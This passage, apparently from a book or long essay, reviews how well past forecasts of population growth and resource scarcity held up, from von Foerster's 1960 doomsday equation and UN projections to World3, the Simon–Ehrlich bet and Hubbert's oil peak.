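This forecast was very accurate for thirty years, but partly by luck. Congress cut immigration sharply in the 1920s and births fell in the Depression, which held the population below the curve in 1940. The post-war baby boom brought it back to the curve by 1950 and then well above it. The ceiling of 197 million was the number that best fitted the censuses up to 1910, not a physical limit. Pearl also applied the method to the world, and in 1936 he and Sophia Gould estimated a ceiling of about 2.6 billion people, which the world passed in the early 1950s.

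### The fear of depopulation

By the 1930s births in much of Europe had fallen too low to replace the parents' generation. The British statistician Enid Charles calculated in 1935 that if birth and death rates kept falling as they had been, the population of England and Wales would drop from about 40 million to little more than 4 million by 2035. The 2021 census counted nearly 60 million.

Charles used the cohort-component method, so her arithmetic was much better than Pearl's, but she extended a fertility trend that soon reversed. English women born around 1907 had fewer than two children on average, whereas those born in the mid-1930s had about 2.4. American demographers made the same mistake. In 1947 Pascal Whelpton's middle forecast was that the population of the United States would peak at about 165 million around 1990, but it reached that number in 1955.

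Forecasters underestimated how fast death rates would fall in poor countries. Frank Notestein, one of the leading demographers of the time, predicted in 1945 that the world would have 3.3 billion people in 2000. It had nearly twice as many, largely because campaigns against disease from the 1940s onward saved far more lives than he had expected.

### The UN's record

The UN's first forecast, made in 1951, was no better. It put the world's population in 1980 at between 3.0 and 3.6 billion, but the actual number was about 4.4 billion. Part of the error was in the starting figures. China's 1953 census found over 100 million more people than many foreign experts had assumed.

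The UN's forecasts of world population improved greatly from 1957 onward. The table shows its main projections for 2000, when the population was about 6.17 billion by current estimates.

| UN revision | Forecast for 2000 (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 6.28 | +2 per cent |
| 1963 | 6.13 | −1 per cent |
| 1968 | 6.49 | +5 per cent |
| 1973 | 6.25 | +1 per cent |
| 1980 | 6.12 | −1 per cent |
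| 1990 | 6.26 | +1 per cent |

These percentages make the UN's forecasts look slightly better than they were, because each forecast started from a known population and the total cannot change much in a few years. Measuring the error in forecast growth is a stricter test. The 1968 revision forecast an increase of about 2.9 billion people by 2000. The actual increase was about 2.6 billion, so the forecast was 12 per cent too high. The 1957 forecast was more accurate over a longer period.

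Forecasts for single countries were much less accurate. A panel of the US National Research Council reported in *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) that the UN's country projections were off, in either direction, by an average of 4.8 per cent after five years and 17 per cent after thirty.

Forecasts of the world total were more accurate than those for individual countries because the countries' errors partly cancelled. If the UN expects two countries to have 150 million people each, and one ends up with 170 million and the other with 130 million, both forecasts are wrong by more than 10 per cent but the total is right. If 25 countries of equal size each have a typical error of 17 per cent and the errors are unrelated, the typical error for their total is a fifth as large, or 3.4 per cent. Errors about births and deaths also offset each other within countries, because the UN often expected too many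 of both.

The same thing has happened to the UN's forecasts for 2100, as the next table shows.

| | Population in 2100, 2013 revision (millions) | Population in 2100, 2024 revision (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1,090 | 630 |
| Nigeria | 910 | 480 |
| Pakistan | 260 | 510 |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | 260 | 430 |
| World | 10,900 | 10,200 |

Between 2013 and 2024 the UN nearly halved its population forecast for Nigeria and nearly doubled its forecast for Pakistan, while its forecast for the world fell by only 6 per cent. Predictions of war rely on the forecasts for particular countries, which can change much more than the world total. A planner who worried in 2013 about Nigerians competing for land would have expected a population of 900 million, nearly twice the UN's 2024 forecast.

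Errors in the forecasts for different countries do not cancel out when they run in the same direction. Notestein underestimated the fall in deaths across most of the poor world, so his errors added up. The UN's current forecasts could go wrong in the same way if births keep falling faster than expected in many countries.

### The doomsday equation

The most famous population forecast of all was far too high. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

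N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87 (mid-November 2026), the denominator approaches zero and the population grows without limit.

Exponential growth, which Malthus called geometrical growth, never does this, because the population always takes the same time to double. In von Foerster's curve, each doubling takes about half the time left until doomsday. With 64 years left, the population doubles in 32 years, then in 16, then in 8. This kind of curve is called hyperbolic.

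The reasoning behind it resembles the feedback Kremer later modelled. Von Foerster's team argued that because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger population may be better at overcoming natural dangers and so may grow faster. They treated humanity as a single player in a game against nature. Most biologists, by contrast, assumed that growth slows as a population becomes crowded and its members compete for food.

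The next table compares the equation with the actual figures. The last two columns show average growth over the following ten years.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth by the equation (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
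| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | | |

For over thirty years, the world's population was larger than the equation predicted. In *Papers on World Population*, the systems scientist Umpleby lists his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", among the later checks. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead in 1994, about halfway to the predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Newsweek that the equation's accuracy began to falter only around 1993 (Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

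But the last two columns show that the theory had failed well before then. It requires growth to speed up for ever, whereas actual growth slowed after the 1960s and fell below the equation's rate during the 1970s. Because the population had started above the curve, the total still looked right for another twenty years, and anyone who checked only that figure in 1990 would have thought the theory was holding up.

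Doubling times show the same failure. The mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) points out in *News just in* that the world's population grew from 2 to 4 billion in the 48 years to 1974, then took another 48 years to reach 8 billion. According to the equation, the second doubling should have taken about 27 years.

The excellent fit to the past was also less impressive than it seemed. Nobody counted the world's population before modern times, so the early figures are rough estimates. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko fitted newer estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023. He found that growth was at first exponential and extremely slow, and was hyperbolic only from about 1700. On his fit, the hyperbolic pattern held for less than three centuries rather than two thousand years, which makes it a weaker basis for a forecast.

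The curve failed because people chose to have fewer children. Women had about five on average in 1960 and have about 2.2 now. Mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for this possibility. The equation did not allow for it, but von Foerster urged people in the article to have fewer children. Its title made the forecast conditional on population growing "as it has grown in the last two" millennia, and the article ended with a call for a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population. This would have meant halving the birth rate and reducing the average family to slightly more than two children, which is close to what happened without any world authority arranging it.

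### What von Foerster meant

Von Foerster's team gave the date a margin of error of about five and a half years either way, so the exact day, which was von Foerster's birthday, was never meant seriously. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported straight away that he did not expect the population to become infinite and was using the equation to get attention.

What von Foerster wanted people to do is less clear. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, searched his papers for an answer. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and always kept a straight face in public, even when defending the article against critics. He once wrote a withering reply to a letter in *Science*, then had to revise it hurriedly when he learned that the letter was a joke. The article was vague about whether the "peoplo-stat" should rely on birth control or coercion, and it attributed the idea of heavy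 taxes on large families to other people.

One exchange of letters in the archive suggests that the article meant birth control. A pregnant woman in Nova Scotia with two teenage children wrote to him in 1960 that women would solve the population problem themselves if the law let them choose how many children to have. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly and promised to use what influence he had. MacEachern does not think this settles the matter, and a kind private letter is limited evidence of what a scientific article meant.

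As the date approached, *Science* published a reassessment by Javier Birchenall, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, the complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha (2026) wrote that Birchenall credited the article with a new kind of model and early successes, and described how it eventually failed. Rocha objected that Birchenall had missed the joke. When Rocha discussed the article with von Foerster, von Foerster told him that he wanted to show the hopelessness of a model in which nothing changes, and to persuade people to act before the planet's limits forced them to.

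Von Foerster proposed that a larger population grows faster, and that part of his theory has failed since the 1970s. He did not predict an infinite population, so its absence does not refute him. His article also dismissed the idea that food would run out, and DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, credits him with being right that human ingenuity would keep most of the world fed.

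The physicists Alessio Zaccone and Kostya Trachenko revisited von Foerster's scenario with a model in which world population could crash by 2064. Zaccone told Gizmodo that the crash scenario illustrated how sensitive population may be to sudden changes and was not a forecast.

### Current projections

The world now has about 8.3 billion people. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The 2024 revision is still the UN's latest. The next was due in July 2026, but The Overpopulation Project, a group that campaigns for smaller populations, reports that the UN has postponed it to 2027, partly because of cuts in aid.

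The UN has changed its mind considerably in the past decade.

| UN revision | Population in 2100 (billions) | Chance of a peak before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 10.9 | about 30 per cent |
| 2015 | 11.2 | 23 per cent |
| 2019 | 10.9 | 27 per cent |
| 2022 | 10.4 | about 50 per cent |
| 2024 | 10.2 | 80 per cent |

Every revision in the table since 2015 has lowered the projected total, which suggests that the UN was slow to accept how few children people would have. A good forecaster could still have changed the odds this much after surprising news, and China's births did fall much faster than the UN had expected.

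One likely reason is that its model assumes very low birth rates will settle around a long-run level, which for many countries is higher than the present one. C-Fam, a conservative advocacy group, criticised an earlier revision for projecting that Japan's rate would rise to 1.81 children per woman by 2050. The criticism was right about Japan, where the rate was 1.15 in 2024.

Other forecasters expect an earlier or lower peak.

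| Forecaster | Peak (billions) | When |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 2024 | 10.3 | mid-2080s |
| IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, central scenario | about 10.2 | around 2080 |
| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, Seattle, 2020 | 9.7 | 2064 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | 9.0 | 2056 |

The lowest forecast comes from the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. They studied 236 countries and territories since 1950 and found that births in 219 of them were following their own downward trend, with no sign of levelling off in any (Marginal Revolution, *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). The recent fall has been largest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. They think the world has probably dropped below replacement for the first time, at about 2.2 children per woman or fewer (Red Star News 红星新闻,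 *新研究* ["New Research"], 2026). The global replacement level is slightly above the usual 2.1 because more girls die young in poor countries.

For the world's population to peak at 9.0 billion, global fertility would have to fall well below replacement within a couple of decades. The United Nations calculates that if women everywhere had just enough children to replace themselves, momentum would still add about 1.4 billion people by 2054, taking the total to 9.6 billion. South Korea and China have already had such a fall in fertility, but Africa, where women still have about four children each, would have to follow quickly. The UN's record is a reason to expect a peak above 9.0 billion, though its recent errors are a reason to expect one below 10.3 billion.

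Population projections diverge widely after the peak. In IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), Samir KC extends four scenarios to 2300 to show the consequences of different assumptions, not to forecast the population. In the central scenario, women eventually have 1.75 children each and the population falls to 4.2 billion. The others range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. The highest is 1.6 times the lowest in 2100 but 16 times the lowest in 2300, because small differences in births compound over eight generations.

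### Where growth will continue

The world total hides three very different groups of countries in the UN's projection.

| Countries | Number | Share of world population, 2024 | Change by 2054 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already past their peak | 63 | 28 per cent | −14 per cent | China, Germany, Japan, Russia |
| Peaking by 2054 | 48 | 10 per cent | +5 per cent | Brazil, Iran, Turkey, Vietnam |
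| Still growing in 2054 | 126 | 62 per cent | +38 per cent | India, Nigeria, Pakistan, United States |

The UN expects the population to double or nearly double by 2054 in nine countries, including Angola, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Niger and Somalia. Africa's fertility rate was almost seven children per woman in the 1970s and is about four now. According to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), the UN expects it to fall below three by 2050 and to about two by the end of the century.

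Population figures are least reliable for the fastest-growing countries, several of which are already at war. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, has not held a census since 1984. Many of these countries do not register all births and deaths, and rely on household surveys that the United States used to pay for. The survey programme stopped when Washington closed its aid agency. An international association of demographers has revived it, but The Overpopulation Project expects surveys to become less frequent.

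Nearly everyone who will be looking for a job in 2045 is already alive, so even large errors in forecasting births would not much change the outlook for surplus labour over the next twenty years. Forecasts of the workforce to 2045 are therefore much more reliable than forecasts of total population in 2100.

### Whether growth could resume

A return to growth would require births to rise again, as they did after the 1930s. Surveys suggest they might. The Conversation's *What pronatalists get wrong about population data* reports that nine in ten American adults have or want children, that their ideal family still has at least two, and that many hold back because of cost and uncertainty. If so, cheaper housing and childcare might raise births, though governments have tried such measures for decades and seldom achieved more than a small increase.

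Part of the recent fall may also be due to timing. If women postpone their first child from 25 to 30, births drop for several years even if every woman eventually has two children. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* therefore distinguishes births in a given year from the number of children women have over their lives. But lifetime numbers have fallen too. The baby boom shows that they can recover to replacement, but Dean Spears and Michael Geruso point out in *After the Spike* (2025) that since 1950 no country where women's lifetime average fell below 1.9 has done so.

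In 2019, Jason Collins and Lionel Page made a more fundamental argument for renewed growth. People from large families tend to have more children, for genetic and cultural reasons. Each generation therefore contains a larger share of people inclined to have many children, and the average number of births per woman should eventually rise. Collins and Page replaced the UN's assumption that this number settles at a fixed level with a model that includes the inherited tendency, and projected a larger world population than the UN did.

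Suppose, as an added example, that 95 of 100 women have 0.8 daughters each on average and the other five have 1.5. If all daughters have as many children as their mothers did, the total falls to 64 after four generations, then rises as women with large families make up more of the population, reaching 105 after seven. But suppose only 60 per cent of the daughters from large families have large families themselves, and the rest average 0.8 daughters like everyone else. Each woman with a large family then has, on average, only 0.9 daughters who also have large families, so that group shrinks too. After seven generations there are 30 women, and the number keeps falling.

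Samuel Arenberg and colleagues made this reply in 2022, showing that inheritance is not enough for long-run growth. The high-fertility group must also have enough children, and enough of those children must stay in it, at least two-thirds in the example. The Amish in North America and ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel currently meet both conditions, but they are a tiny share of humanity and would need many generations to change the world total. Nobody can be confident that their habits will last that long. French Canadians were famous for their large families until the middle of the twentieth century, but by the 1980s Quebec had one of the lowest birth rates in the world.

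The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom describe another way growth could resume. If computers could run human minds, or programs with equal abilities, owners could copy them in hours instead of waiting twenty years for a child to grow up. Owners would profit from making more copies until competition drove wages down to the cost of each copy's hardware and electricity. This would be a Malthusian trap with computers in place of food. It depends on technology that does not yet exist, at least for human minds, and on governments allowing unlimited copying. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, similarly suggests that artificial intelligence could restart von Foerster's feedback by adding researchers without adding people. Technological progress would then speed up again without faster growth in the number of humans who need land and food.

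## How forecasts of scarcity have done

Scarcity is harder to forecast than population because it depends not only on births, deaths and migration but also on how much food, metal and oil people will learn to produce. The best-known forecasters of the past sixty years greatly underestimated that production. Their critics were mostly right about goods that people buy and sell, but have a much weaker record on groundwater and the climate, which hardly anyone pays to use.

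### Famine in the 1970s

In 1967 the American brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!*. They expected famine across poor countries by 1975 and thought the United States would have too little grain to save everyone. They therefore proposed sending American food only to countries it could still save, and they judged India and Egypt beyond help. A year later the biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes anyone started.

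| Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Famine across the poor world by 1975 | Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and the Sahel, but no general famine | Wrong |
| India beyond help | Population rose from about 500 million to over 1.4 billion, the wheat harvest grew about tenfold, and India became the largest exporter of rice | Wrong |
| Egypt beyond help | Population more than tripled, and Egypt buys much of its wheat abroad | Wrong, but Egypt depends on imports |
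| Hundreds of millions of famine deaths in the 1970s | Roughly 3 to 4 million | At least fifty times too high |

The world's food supply rose from about 2,300 calories per person a day in the mid-1960s to nearly 3,000 now, while the population more than doubled. Ehrlich's explanation also doesn't fit the famines that did occur well. Sen found that Bangladesh had more rice per person in 1974, the year of its famine, than in the years around it. Labourers had lost wages because of floods just as rice became more expensive. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge government starved its own people.

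The forecasts looked more reasonable at the time. India's monsoon failed in 1965 and again in 1966, and the country had to import about 10 million tonnes of grain in a year, mostly from the United States. But if the United States had followed the Paddocks' advice, it would have ended food aid to India just before harvests there began to rise sharply.

### The Green Revolution and its costs

Traditional wheat is tall, so if farmers give it a lot of fertiliser, the heavy ears pull the stalks over and the grain rots. In Mexico the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug crossed tall wheat with a Japanese dwarf variety. The new plants had short, stiff stalks and put more of their growth into grain. Breeders in the Philippines did the same for rice. India bought 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest roughly doubled between 1965 and 1972.

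The new seeds did well only with plenty of water and fertiliser. Farmers worldwide now use about ten times as much nitrogen fertiliser as in the early 1960s. Factories make most of it from natural gas, so when gas prices rise, farmers soon pay more for fertiliser. Some of the fertiliser washes into rivers and coastal waters, where it feeds algae that use up the oxygen. In the Indian state of Punjab, farmers get free electricity for their pumps and a guaranteed price for rice, which needs a lot of water. The water table has fallen by about half a metre a year in much of the state.

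The effect of new farming methods on surplus labour varied with the ownership of land. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contrasts Punjab with Mexico. Land in Punjab was unusually evenly divided, and farm jobs there grew faster than the population. Real wages in the eastern part rose by 16 per cent between 1963 and 1968. In Mexico, 3 per cent of farms produced 80 per cent of the extra output. Between 1950 and 1960, the number of days the average landless labourer there worked each year fell from 194 to 100, and his real income fell from 68 dollars to 56. Large farmers could afford the new methods first, and the profits encouraged them to buy machines and more land. Mexico therefore had both more food and more surplus labour.

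Borlaug himself said in 1970 that the new seeds had given humanity only a breathing space, which it should use to slow population growth. Birth rates then fell, which is one reason the predicted famines have not simply come later.

### How World3 works

The Club of Rome, a group of business leaders, officials and scientists, commissioned *The Limits to Growth*. World3, the computer model built for the study, follows five quantities worldwide: population, industrial capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution.

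Population and capital both feed their own growth, because more people have more children and more factories make more equipment for new factories. As the world fills up, shortages and pollution raise the death rate and slow investment, but only after a delay. A baby takes about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, and some pollutants take twenty years to make people ill. *The Limits to Growth* compares this to a blindfolded driver steering by a passenger's instructions, where the delay does little harm at walking pace but causes a crash at high speed.

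In the "standard run", which assumes that people go on behaving as they had before 1970, industry uses up the best ores and has to put more and more of its capital into mining. A made-up example shows how this can shrink an economy. Suppose factories produce 100 units a year. People consume 60, mining takes 5, and replacing worn-out machines takes 20, which leaves 15 for new factories. If poorer ores mean that mining takes 25, and people still consume 60, only 15 units remain for replacing machines, which still takes 20. The stock of machines shrinks, so next year's output is lower. In the standard run, farming then suffers because it depends on industry for fertiliser and fuel. The population keeps rising until hunger and poor health care push up the death rate.

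The authors then tried adding one remedy after another.

| Assumption | What stops growth before 2100 |
|---|---|
| No change (the standard run) | Shortage of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| The same, with recycling that cuts the need for new materials to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Shortage of food |
| The same, with farm yields also doubled | Pollution |
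| The same, with perfect birth control as well | Shortages of food and resources, and pollution |

Doubling the resources delays their exhaustion only slightly if their use keeps growing. The standard run assumes enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grew by 4 per cent a year, that stock would last about 60 years, and twice as much would last about 16 years longer.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the model, which applies each remedy only once while growth continues. Industrial output was growing by 7 per cent a year when *The Limits to Growth* was written. At that rate it quadruples in about 20 years, which cancels a one-time cut in pollution per unit of output to a quarter. If technology kept cutting pollution per unit by 7 per cent a year, total pollution would hardly rise. *The Limits to Growth* assumes that such progress runs out, whereas Simon assumed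 that it does not. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) makes the related criticism that the design of the scenarios makes every path based on growth end in collapse.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) said that its graphs were not exact predictions. It compared the model to knowing that a ball thrown into the air will come down, without knowing when or where. It did not predict that the world would run out of resources by 1990, as is often claimed. But it did make one firm forecast, that without major changes the growth of population and industry would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", which means by 2072.

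World3 also includes no countries, governments or wars, so even a perfect match with the data would not show that scarcity makes people fight.

### Comparing World3 with the data

In three papers, the Australian physicist Graham Turner compared the 1972 scenarios with later data, and each time he concluded that the world was closest to the standard run. In the last, *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014), he noted that in the standard run industrial output per person starts to fall sharply in about 2015, death rates rise from 2020 and population falls after about 2030.

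The first predicted change did not happen. Manufacturing output per person was about 16 per cent higher in 2023 than in 2015. Death rates did rise in 2020 and 2021, but because of Covid-19, and they have since fallen.

In her thesis *Update to Limits to Growth*, Branderhorst (2020) compared four scenarios from a newer version of World3 with data on ten measures, such as births, food and industrial output. She counted how often each scenario was closest to the data, allowing ties. On two measures, no scenario was close enough to count. She turned the thesis into an article in 2021 under the name Gaya Herrington.

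| Scenario | What happens in it | Times closest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Collapse from lack of resources | 4 |
| Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Very fast technical progress | A milder decline, as technology becomes expensive | 7 |
| Technical progress, smaller families and a limit on industry | No decline | 3 |

This study's results do not support the conclusion newspapers drew from it, that society was on course to collapse. The scenario that most often came closest to the data has no collapse, and Branderhorst called her findings preliminary because the four scenarios diverge mainly after 2020. For pollution and resources they had not diverged at all, so no data could have favoured one over another. Actual food per person was higher than in every scenario, and the actual death rate had not begun to rise as it did in all four.

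Suppose one forecaster says that a city will grow from 1 million people to 2 million and then shrink, and another says that it will keep growing. When the city reaches 1.8 million, both have been right, so their success does not show which to believe next. World3 has the same problem. It had also been adjusted to match figures up to 1990, so only the years since then test it, and in all four scenarios most variables kept rising during those years.

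Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer to adjust up to 35 of the model's settings to better fit the past fifty years, which reduced the overall error by 18 per cent. In the recalibrated model, a collapse caused by lack of resources begins between 2024 and 2030.

A better fit is no surprise with so many settings to adjust, and some of the new values make little sense. One implies 102 workers for every 100 people of working age. Another cuts the time it takes to develop land for cities and industry from ten years to about six months. The fit for food became slightly worse, and the error for human welfare doubled. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing of the peak, and say the model cannot usefully predict what follows it.

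Their curve already looks doubtful. A blog essay of January 2026, *A New Calculation of Global Trends*, points out that it implied a serious slump by 2025 at the latest, but world vehicle production did not fall accordingly. According to ICREA's *50 years after the Limits to Growth report*, a 2025 review by researchers critical of economic growth found increasing evidence that endless growth is incompatible with the planet's wellbeing. That could be true even though industrial output has not collapsed as forecast, because environmental damage can build up while output is rising.

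### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

Economists had objected from the start that World3 has no prices, and so nothing in it makes people use less of a scarce metal or replace it. In 1980 Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich accepted, and he and two colleagues chose 200 dollars' worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, 1,000 dollars in all. If the same quantities cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would.

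Prices in general rose by about 58 per cent over the decade, so the metals needed to be worth about 1,580 dollars in 1990 to keep their value. They were worth about 1,004 dollars, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for the difference, 576.07 dollars. All five metals had become cheaper after inflation, by 36 per cent on average according to Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet*, while the world's population grew by 850 million.

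Simon was also lucky with the timing. Metals were expensive in 1980, and a deep recession soon followed. The price of tin fell furthest, partly because an international cartel that had held it up ran out of money in 1985. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) reran the bet with prices from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of the time, and by a wide margin.

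Ehrlich could win most ten-year bets on metal prices without metals becoming steadily scarcer. If a price rises by 20 per cent in each of three decades and falls by 42 per cent in the fourth, he wins three bets out of four, yet the price ends where it began. Something like this seems to have happened. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data looked at each metal decade by decade and found that the winner kept changing. Econlib quotes her conclusion that the real prices of the five metals are not much different from those in 1900.

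The result of a longer bet depends on the starting date. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, found that only copper and chromium were more expensive in real terms in 2024 than in 1980, which favours Simon. But only copper and nickel were cheaper in 2024 than in 1900, which favours Ehrlich.

Simon has a better case if we compare prices with wages, as he preferred to do. Suppose that, after inflation, a quantity of copper costs 100 dollars in both 1900 and 2020, while the hourly wage rises from 5 dollars to 30. A worker needed 20 hours to earn the copper in 1900 but little more than 3 hours in 2020. By this measure metals have become much more plentiful, but only for people whose wages rose.

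Even a correct price can mislead, because it reflects what buyers and sellers know and expect now and may stay low until shortly before a shortage. It also leaves out damage that the mine's owner does not pay for, such as a poisoned river. Donella Meadows reported that Ehrlich was unrepentant after losing. Ehrlich compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far.

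Some recent price rises have political causes. China, which produces about four-fifths of the world's tungsten, restricted exports in February 2025. The price more than doubled within a year, although the metal was no rarer in the ground. Copper passed 13,000 dollars a tonne for the first time in January 2026, as demand for power lines and data centres grew and accidents closed large mines.

### Hubbert's peak

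In 1956 the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert made the most successful forecast of scarcity, at least for a time. He reasoned that a region's oil output follows a bell-shaped curve, rising as companies find the large, easy fields and falling as they are left with small, difficult ones. The area under the curve equals all the oil the region will ever produce. He calculated that output in the United States, excluding Alaska, would peak in about 1965 if that total was 150 billion barrels, and in about 1970 if it was 200 billion.

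American oil output did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen to about 5 million. Many people then expected world output to follow. But oil prices had risen above 100 dollars a barrel, which made it profitable to drill sideways into shale and crack the rock with water and sand. American output passed its old peak in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024.

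Hubbert's curve failed for the same reason as Pearl and Reed's population curve. He based it on the amount of oil recoverable with the methods and at the prices he knew, and that amount grew when those changed. His world forecast failed sooner. He expected output to peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year, but output that year was about twice as high and still rising.

The forecast was still useful to anyone planning for the 1970s and 1980s. American oil output stayed below its 1970 peak for nearly fifty years, and for much of that time the United States relied partly on imports from the Persian Gulf, where it went to war in 1991. Governments made policy under the shortage for a generation before invention ended it.

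### Food prices and hunger in 2026

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a United Nations agency, publishes an index of world food prices, with the 2014–16 average set at 100. In August the index reached its highest level in almost four years (Bhowmik 2026). In November it was 132.0, 5.4 per cent higher than a year earlier (FAO 2026).

FAO expects the world to grow 3 billion tonnes of cereals in 2026, slightly less than in 2025 but more than it forecasts people will use, so the harvest is not the main problem. That is about 360 kilograms per person, or almost a kilogram a day, although much of it goes to animals and fuel. The agency is more worried about 2027, because fertiliser and fuel are expensive and farmers may plant less. El Niño, a weather pattern, could also reduce some harvests.

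UN News (2026) reports that about 645 million people went hungry in 2025, or 7.8 per cent of the world's population, compared with 8.6 per cent in 2022. The total fell by nearly 14 million in the last year, but that is well within the margin of error, since the United Nations gives a range of 608 to 696 million. For the first time, Africa has more hungry people than any other continent, with 309 million. By a broader measure, which also counts people who cannot rely on getting enough good food, 25.8 per cent of the world and 56.6 per cent of Africa were short of food (IISD, 2026).

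Africa also has the fastest population growth and the most conflicts, but the order of events often suggests that war causes hunger there, rather than hunger causing war. ISAAA's *UN SOFI* (2026), a summary of the previous year's hunger report, attributes rising hunger in Africa and western Asia to conflict and food inflation. In 2025 the UN-backed body that classifies food crises confirmed famine in Gaza and in parts of Sudan. In both places the war came first, and fighting and blockades kept food from people.

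The war in Ukraine had a similar effect on world prices. The food price index peaked in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, at about 160, based on figures in Reuters' *World food prices fall for third month in November, UN's FAO says* (2025). Russia and Ukraine had supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports. The war caused only part of the rise, since the pandemic and expensive energy had already pushed the index to about 140 by February.

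Food prices peaked in 2022 without a wave of new wars in countries that import their food, which suggests that high prices do not usually lead to war. They did bring unrest. In Sri Lanka, which had run out of foreign currency for fuel and food and had briefly banned chemical fertiliser, crowds drove the president from office that July, but no civil war followed. The better evidence that shortages can lead to fighting comes from local ones, such as those caused by drought on African herders' land, which world prices do not reflect.

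### Scarcity without a price

Simon's argument depends on someone paying more as a resource runs down. A farmer in Punjab pays nothing for groundwater or the electricity to pump it. Suppose 100 farmers share an underground reservoir. If one of them leaves 100 cubic metres in the ground for next year, he can expect to get back about one, because his neighbours will pump the rest. He therefore has almost no reason to save water, however scarce it becomes, and inventors have few customers for water-saving devices. His grain is cheap partly because its price doesn't include the water he has used up.

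The climate is a larger case of the same problem. Governments charge for only about 28 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, often at a low rate. Shale oil ended a shortage of oil, which had a price, but added to emissions that are mostly unpriced. Branderhorst makes this point against the economists who criticised World3. Those economists expected rising scarcity to bring higher taxes on polluting fuels, but one estimate puts fossil fuel subsidies at 6.5 per cent of world output. Most of that is damage that fuel users do not pay for, rather than money from governments.

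In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered to bet Simon 1,000 dollars on each of fifteen such trends, including higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide in the air and less farmland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. Over the next ten years, most of the fifteen trends went as Ehrlich and Schneider expected. Life expectancy also rose, as Simon expected.

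People can deal with a shortage of something that has no price, but they need a government or an agreement to do it. Punjab's farmers have no such agreement about their water, but governments reached one about the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In the 1970s chemists found that gases in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the layer. Nobody owned it or could charge for damaging it. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, manufacturers developed substitutes, and the layer is slowly recovering.
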